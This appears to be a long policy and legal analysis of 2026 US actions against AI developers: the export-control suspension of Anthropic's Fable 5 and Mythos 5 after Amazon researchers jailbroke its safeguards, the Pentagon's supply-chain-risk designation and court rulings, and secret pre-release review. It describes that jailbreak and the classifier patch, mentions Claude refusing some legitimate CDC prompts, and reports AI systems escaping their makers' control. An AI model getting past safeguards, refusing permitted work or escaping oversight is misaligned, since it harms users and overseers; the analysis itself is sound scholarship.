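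Under the deemed-export rule in American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, that counts as exporting the designs to India, even if they never leave the building. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

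Because Lutnick included deemed exports, Anthropic could not comply by blocking internet traffic from abroad. It would have had to know the citizenship and immigration status of every user in the United States, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It would also have had to lock out its own foreign staff. Business customers faced a similar problem with their employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told them to consider whether they needed their own nationality checks. Facing criminal penalties, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody.

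Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model off the market for Americans too. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they turned to export law, which supports that reading. Congress has not given anyone a general power to recall an AI model from American users, but officials did so through a rule about foreigners.

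### Is using a hosted model an export?

Whether the order was lawful depends on what Anthropic would have exported by leaving the models on. Lawyers have considered whether the export would be the models' weights, their answers, or the use of the models itself.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers when people use it. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would therefore miss ordinary users and instead affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers the company might need to repair the safeguards.

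A model's answers might also count. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some software for conducting cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build such software, the explanation could be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two objections to this defense of the order. First, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Second, the answers did not exist yet, and the bureau has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

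That leaves the use of the models, which is what Lutnick restricted. In 2016 the bureau explained that a person who sees an item briefly does not necessarily receive the technology in it. Someone using Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. That suggests the House thought existing law did not cover them, though it may only have wanted to settle doubts about whether it did.

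The government's best answer is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so the government could argue that giving people access to a model slowly releases its abilities. The Harvard essay compares models to ordinary software in response. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. Distillation also takes many queries, so it might justify limits on accounts that send millions of them, but it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian who asks ten questions a day.

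Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The published text made the government's position look weaker. Lutnick relied on 15 CFR 744.22, which covers exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He did not say which military-intelligence use Fable 5 would serve, and he applied the restriction to citizens of every country, which barred Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from working on the company's own models.

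Lutnick also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the Act requires for such controls. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the factual basis of the finding on military intelligence.

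Sanctions law would have been no easier to use. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA, so that statute may cover hosted software more easily than the export rules do. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard essay also considers an existing emergency order about foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. It finds this a poor fit because the order was designed for imports and has officials decide which particular countries or persons are adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

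Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Legion, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The suit ended in dismissal after access returned, according to Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

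*Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export, and the department remains free to rely on the same theory again. Importers needed more than a year to defeat the IEEPA tariffs, while an 18-day order will usually end before a court can rule on it. A company that wants its product back online also has a strong reason to make a deal with the government instead of seeking a ruling.

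### Did the shutdown make anyone safer?

Officials published little evidence for the order, but they had some reason to worry. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards almost immediately. Anthropic had also warned that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Sacks described Amazon's technique as making a cyber weapon operable. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself because it kept describing its product as a munition in press releases and the government came to believe it.

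Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited the single flaw. If these results are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work that evening with a competing product, and the share of harm averted, *e* in the worked sum, would have been close to zero for this technique.

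Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June. But anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the comparison, which makes a false claim risky. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers did not see the original safeguards as the weak point that the order implied.

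The order did little to protect against jailbreaks that nobody had found yet, which a more cautious argument for it would treat as the greater danger. On that view, withdrawing a model for a few weeks to test it again could be sensible even if Amazon's example was trivial. But the main repair was a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government then let the model return. A patch for one technique offers little protection against different ones. The extra testing perhaps made Fable 5 somewhat safer by 1 July, but anyone who feared an undiscovered universal jailbreak in June had nearly as much reason to fear one in July.

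The new classifier also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would usually still reach something harmless. It considers the Amazon technique an example of this.

The dispute did make one real gap obvious, which is that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

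- how much ability it gives the user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two points, but it might score high on the last two because it seems to have needed little more than a reworded question. Officials who looked at how easy the jailbreak was could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from engineers who looked at how little it added, even though both had the same facts.

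The order took the strongest tools away from people who repair software. Project Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for many of them, including those outside the United States. On 14 June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Many of the signatories presumably had a commercial interest in regaining access, so their view of the risk deserves less weight. Their account of what they lost is more reliable because they had used the models.

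Allies also lost the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal stunted the cyber capabilities of friendly countries. According to The State of AI, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the G7 that the episode was a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. If allied governments switch to Chinese or open-weight models as a result, the next American order will protect fewer people.

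Nobody has reported an attack that the shutdown prevented or allowed. On the public evidence, withdrawing the models gave little or no protection against the jailbreak that prompted the order and modestly harmed defenders. Officials may hold classified evidence that would change this assessment. The order probably did more good as leverage, since it helped bring about better channels for reporting jailbreaks and earlier government testing.

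### Who decided, and on what terms the models returned

The Commerce Department published no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to stay on the market, held no hearing, and made no public finding that anybody had used Fable 5 in an attack or was about to. The four House members had to ask Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. Legislators can do little to check this power without knowing who holds it.

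The models came back on negotiated terms. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let more than 100 listed companies and institutions, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence, and reserved his right to change the list at any time. Anthropic had previously chosen the model's users itself, so for Mythos 5 the order mainly moved that choice from the company to a cabinet secretary. An organisation that wants to stay on the list now has a reason not to annoy the Commerce Secretary, though some governments would say the choice belongs with him.

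When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council adds that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. The company will:

- give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
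- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- share its threat reports with the government before publishing them
- assign staff and a significant amount of compute to government testing and joint research

Several of these are good safety measures. Testers who see a model before its release can find a jailbreak before attackers do, and Anthropic was already cooperating with the government on testing before the order. But Anthropic accepted the terms in private talks while the government was keeping the company's newest products off the market. The government gained lasting influence over future releases, although President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made pre-release review voluntary. Other developers still don't know which commitments would protect them from a similar letter.

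Amazon's role is awkward because it reported a company that it had invested in and did business with. It had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and its stake accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026). It also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to its models through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon therefore stood to lose money if the models went offline, which counts against the idea that it was trying to harm Anthropic. Some reports suggest that it took the finding to Anthropic before going to the White House. The simplest explanation for its decision to report the finding may be that its researchers were worried.

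The larger problem is that the process had no safeguard against an accuser with worse motives. Jassy could speak directly to the treasury secretary, and a privately reported test led to a worldwide withdrawal within three days of the models' release. A rival could make the same kind of complaint. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also helping Anthropic draft the framework for scoring jailbreaks. They have the expertise, but they compete in the same market, and officials may judge smaller developers by a standard that their largest competitors wrote.

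Many observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had excluded the company as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and that dispute is still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order, and one US official said the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI companies. But officials lifted the order after 18 days, which is some evidence against that motive. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a hostile one, and a later administration could exploit that uncertainty.

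Anthropic objected to how the Commerce Department had acted, but not to the power in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, the company repeated that it wanted the government to have such a power, but under a transparent process set out in statute.

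Commercial and political pressure probably shortened the order more than any formal check did. Large companies wanted the models back, members of Congress asked for an explanation by 26 June, and Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to hurry, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic also benefited from its size. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. A start-up with a few thousand customers could run out of money under the same order before anyone influential complained. Even Anthropic still sees a threat, and it warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer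 relationships* (2026).

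## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which made observers suspicious of the June order, began over contract terms. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this history, which neither side contests.

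Agencies used a version called Claude Gov, whose terms allowed much that the public terms forbade, including some offensive cyber operations. The terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions.

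In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the wording, and Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some agencies up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

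### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On 24 February, Hegseth had also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, according to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. TechRadar reported the threat that week, and the government did not dispute Heck's account in court. Hegseth never carried out the threat.

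Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It mainly lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also direct how companies distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. Other parts of the Act let the government finance production and demand information from industry, and officials had already used the information power on AI developers. Willfully disobeying a priority order is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison.

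It is much less clear that the Act could remove a safeguard. Priority orders work best when a company already sells what the government wants, such as ammunition. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were terms of sale, and that it did not sell a Claude retrained for autonomous killing. The government could have replied that it wanted the same Claude Gov with two clauses deleted, and that the Act would be useless if suppliers could escape it through their own terms.

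Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought Hegseth's threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as essential and the other as dangerous. They make more sense if he wanted control of a valuable tool and would either force Anthropic to cooperate or replace it. But the designation was formally justified by the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software, and it would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying that software.

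### The two procurement statutes

Hegseth used two similar-looking laws that let officials keep risky suppliers out of government systems. Anthropic won under one and lost under the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
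| Safeguards before acting | Consultation with procurement officials, written findings, an explanation to Congress | Written findings, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond |
| Exception for urgency | None needed, as the supplier has no right to advance notice under the statute | An urgent national security finding lets the secretary act first |
| Where the case went | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
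| Result in 2026 | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the exclusion 2 to 1 |

Under both laws the secretary must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The emergency power in this case is the urgency exception in section 4713. According to a law firm's summary in The National Law Review, Hegseth found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, and so excluded Anthropic before hearing from it. The department sent its supporting documents on 19 March and rejected the company's response on 3 June, three months after the exclusion.

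The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which makes its claim of urgency hard to believe. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic told the court in March that the department was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. Officials could have had good reason to start a slow removal quickly, especially during a military conflict. But hearing the company for a few weeks before starting a six-month removal would have done little harm, and the department could act without anyone outside it confirming the urgency.

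### The California judgment

Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She read section 3252 as covering covert attacks, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. He wrote it three days after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who would have had no stake in the negotiations. The statute also requires an explanation to Congress of the less intrusive measures considered, but Hegseth's letters to the committees did not include one.

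Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it. Deployed copies do not change, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. Government lawyers then dropped the claim about a mid-operation shutdown and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that if they wanted to. She held that the department had violated Anthropic's right to due process, partly because a hearing beforehand could have cleared up the misunderstanding.

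Judge Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that its hostility in the press was one reason the risk had grown. The government said Anthropic's refusal to change the contract was reason enough. Lin noted that the department had accepted the same limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

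The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Even so, in the four weeks before the injunction, the ban led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about working with it, and one partner to switch to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Judge Lin's ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

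After the judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court for the western states to wait for the ruling in Washington. An alert in The National Law Review, written after that ruling, reported no further action in the California case.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

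On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion in a majority opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

The decision depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". The majority read it as arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in the majority's view it manipulates the model's design, and the department could reasonably fear that the next version would refuse work it needed. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In California,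 it had helped Anthropic that the company could not alter a deployed model. The majority's reasoning avoided that point because the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train.

The majority was equally deferential about procedure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later presented its case to the department and lost. That weakens the notice requirement, since the official who has already excluded the supplier decides whether an earlier hearing would have changed his mind. The majority also let the secretary make a "clean break" instead of examining whether less intrusive measures would work for each use of Claude.

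Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between meeting the secretary's demands and being labelled a supply-chain risk.

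Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's is so broad. The National Law Review's summary points out that a software company could now count as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off customers who do not pay, or if it sends out updates. Congress may have wanted broad language, since it wrote section 4713 after section 3252 and replaced "an adversary" with "any person". But that change determines who can pose the risk, and does little to show whether the law covers an open refusal.

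The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. The D.C. majority found that the department excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term, and noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Judge Lin took the continued negotiation as a sign that officials did not believe their own warnings. Both conclusions may be partly right, because the courts were reviewing different measures. The refusal explains why the department stopped using Claude, but not why the ban covered agencies with no role in defense or why contractors were ordered to cut unrelated business ties.

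On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and the exclusion remains in force for Pentagon work, though this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

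### Should a supplier be able to refuse a military?

The department also has a serious argument unrelated to sabotage. Soldiers who plan around a tool need to know that it will work, and a model's refusals are harder to predict than engine failures. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, though Anthropic soon fixed the problem. Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been unworkable in combat.

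Officials were more worried by another episode, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration.

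Hegseth's other complaint was that "unelected tech executives" should not have a veto over the armed forces. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and Anthropic could change its red lines whenever it liked. If a supplier refused to help defend the country for a foolish reason, it would be as hard to correct as one that refused for a good reason. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about concentrated power, because a company that controls a uniquely capable model has a lot of power.

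Anthropic's veto was weak. It covered only Anthropic's own product, the company could not enforce it technically, and Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. According to a news report in the court record, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. Because the Pentagon could hire a competitor, Anthropic's refusal did not give it control over the military. The refusal was also a limited safeguard, since the Pentagon could perhaps use another model for surveillance that Claude would not do.

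The phrase "all lawful uses" is also less reassuring than it seems. The department's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what is lawful, and outsiders may not learn their answer. The government relied on a secret reading of section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect phone records in bulk. A contract forbidding mass surveillance would have given a company grounds to object even though the government's lawyers did not. Contract limits are a poor substitute for legislation on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but they can cover a gap that Congress has left.

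The department could have dealt with unreliability by not renewing the contract or by choosing another supplier. It argued that ordinary procurement would not protect it if Anthropic worked as a subcontractor for another company. That would be a real gap, but Judge Lin noted that existing rules already restrict some subcontracting, and Michael's memo did not mention the problem. Other agencies kept seeking Anthropic's help. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos Preview around April, according to news reports in the court record. Officials are unlikely to have let an intelligence agency install the latest version of Anthropic's software if they thought the company was likely to sabotage it.

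On the public record, the exclusion averted little or no harm. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had interfered or planned to. The department did ensure that it would not depend on a supplier that might refuse, but it could have achieved most of that by ending the contract. The designation also stigmatized Anthropic, had effects beyond the contract, and served as a warning to other companies.

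### What it does to a developer's incentive to set limits

A developer that refuses a government's terms expects to lose the contract, which for Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Taking $2 billion as the low end, that loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value. Even a one in ten chance of a $2 billion loss would double a developer's expected cost of refusing, from $200 million to $400 million.

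Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, and Amodei told customers that the formal letter left the vast majority of them unaffected (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Judge Lin's injunction blocks the widest measures, so a company that refuses today risks less than Anthropic did in February. But the law still lets the secretary shut such a company out of the department's supply chain, and customers may leave out of fear before a court intervenes.

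Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the safeguard itself also creates legal risk. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, so does training it to refuse help with a biological weapon. No official has threatened a developer over that refusal, and a secretary would still have to make written findings. But the definition no longer distinguishes that refusal from others, so developers have to rely on officials to do so. The easiest response is to sell the government a version with as few trained refusals as possible and leave the rest to the customer's judgment.

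The designation may also encourage AI developers to keep quiet about their reservations. Anthropic publicly explained and defended its limits, and the department cited the company's conduct in the press when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A developer attracts less attention if it keeps its reservations private, or signs an "all lawful uses" clause and hopes that nobody asks for the uses it fears. Legislators and the public would then know less about what the strongest models can safely do. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the California court that the measures would chill professional debate about "catastrophic misuse". So far this is a prediction, but employees of OpenAI and Google, whose companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

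Anthropic kept both limits despite the exclusion. By the time of the September ruling, its reported valuation had passed $900 billion, which the D.C. majority cited in doubting that the label had done much damage. The injunction probably helped, as did having models that other agencies wanted. A smaller developer with an ordinary model could not count on having the money for two lawsuits or on the government still needing it. Staying out of defense work would avoid this kind of exclusion, but not an order under the Defense Production Act, which applies even to companies that never bid for a contract.

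## Secret review before release and government-approved users

Since June 2026, the US government has also had a part in the release of AI models, even those from developers that never sell to the military. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It invites developers to show the government their strongest models before anyone else can use them, and describes the arrangement as voluntary.

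A voluntary scheme can work as a licence if refusing costs more than agreeing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-week delay costs a developer 1 unit of income a day, or 14 in total. Shutting down a model after release costs more per day because customers already depend on it. At 5 units a day, a shutdown as long as the 19 days that Anthropic's models were offline would cost 95. A developer that puts the chance of a shutdown above about 15 percent then does better by accepting the delay. Officials don't have to threaten anyone for this to work, as long as developers remember what happened in June.

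### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials use a classified procedure to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director, after consulting other agencies, decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early so that they can find and repair flaws in their own systems. The order sets no criteria for the choice, though elsewhere it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools.

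The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can then have the model before the public gets it. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's commentary. The firm predicted that taking part would be "closer to de facto mandatory", because a developer that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

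The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls. The order also says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it, when no outsider has the expertise to catch an error. Too high a threshold would let a dangerous model through without review, and too low a threshold would delay harmless models. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

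### GPT-5.6 and its approved users

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before officials had finished designing it. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and opened the model to the public on 9 July.

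It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that the company sent officials a list. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that the administration approved customers case by case, on criteria nobody has explained. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at about 20. OpenAI did not name these organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any rural hospitals or local utilities.

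When Axios reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. That is hard to reconcile with what Axios had heard two weeks earlier, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had agreed to the limited preview because that was the strongest path to wider availability, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". But it also gave its own reason for a phased release, that tests cannot capture every way someone might misuse a model.

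The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the order set up an involuntary approval regime. But OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before 12 June, so it would probably have accepted some delay anyway. What followed Anthropic's refusal in June is better evidence of a hidden licence.

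### The framework stays secret

The executive order gave officials 60 days to write the detailed rules, which they call the voluntary framework. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that they finished in early August and invited AI companies to a meeting about it, but would not tell the press what it contained. The White House then said it would keep the document secret. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces give the same critic's view.

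Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, while most open-source developers have not. A company that knows the threshold can plan its training and launch dates around it. A small laboratory has to guess, and may promise customers a release date before it learns that its model qualifies for review. Groups on the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the rules.

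Some of the secrecy makes sense. If officials published the exact tests, a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export law has handled the same problem for decades. The government publishes simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies know whether the rules apply to them, and keeps its assessment methods classified. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but she objects that nobody outside knows when the 30 days start, what justifies extending them or what happens when they run out.

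The partner lists have the same defect. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models by August, with no published rules on eligibility. An approved bank can repair its systems weeks before a rival, and an approved software company can build products on a model that its competitors cannot use. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

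### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September, after a run of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their makers' control, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, and they agreed to a second voluntary arrangement. It covers how companies control their own models, while the framework covers what they show the government. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing".

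On 3 December officials met six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's summary:

- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
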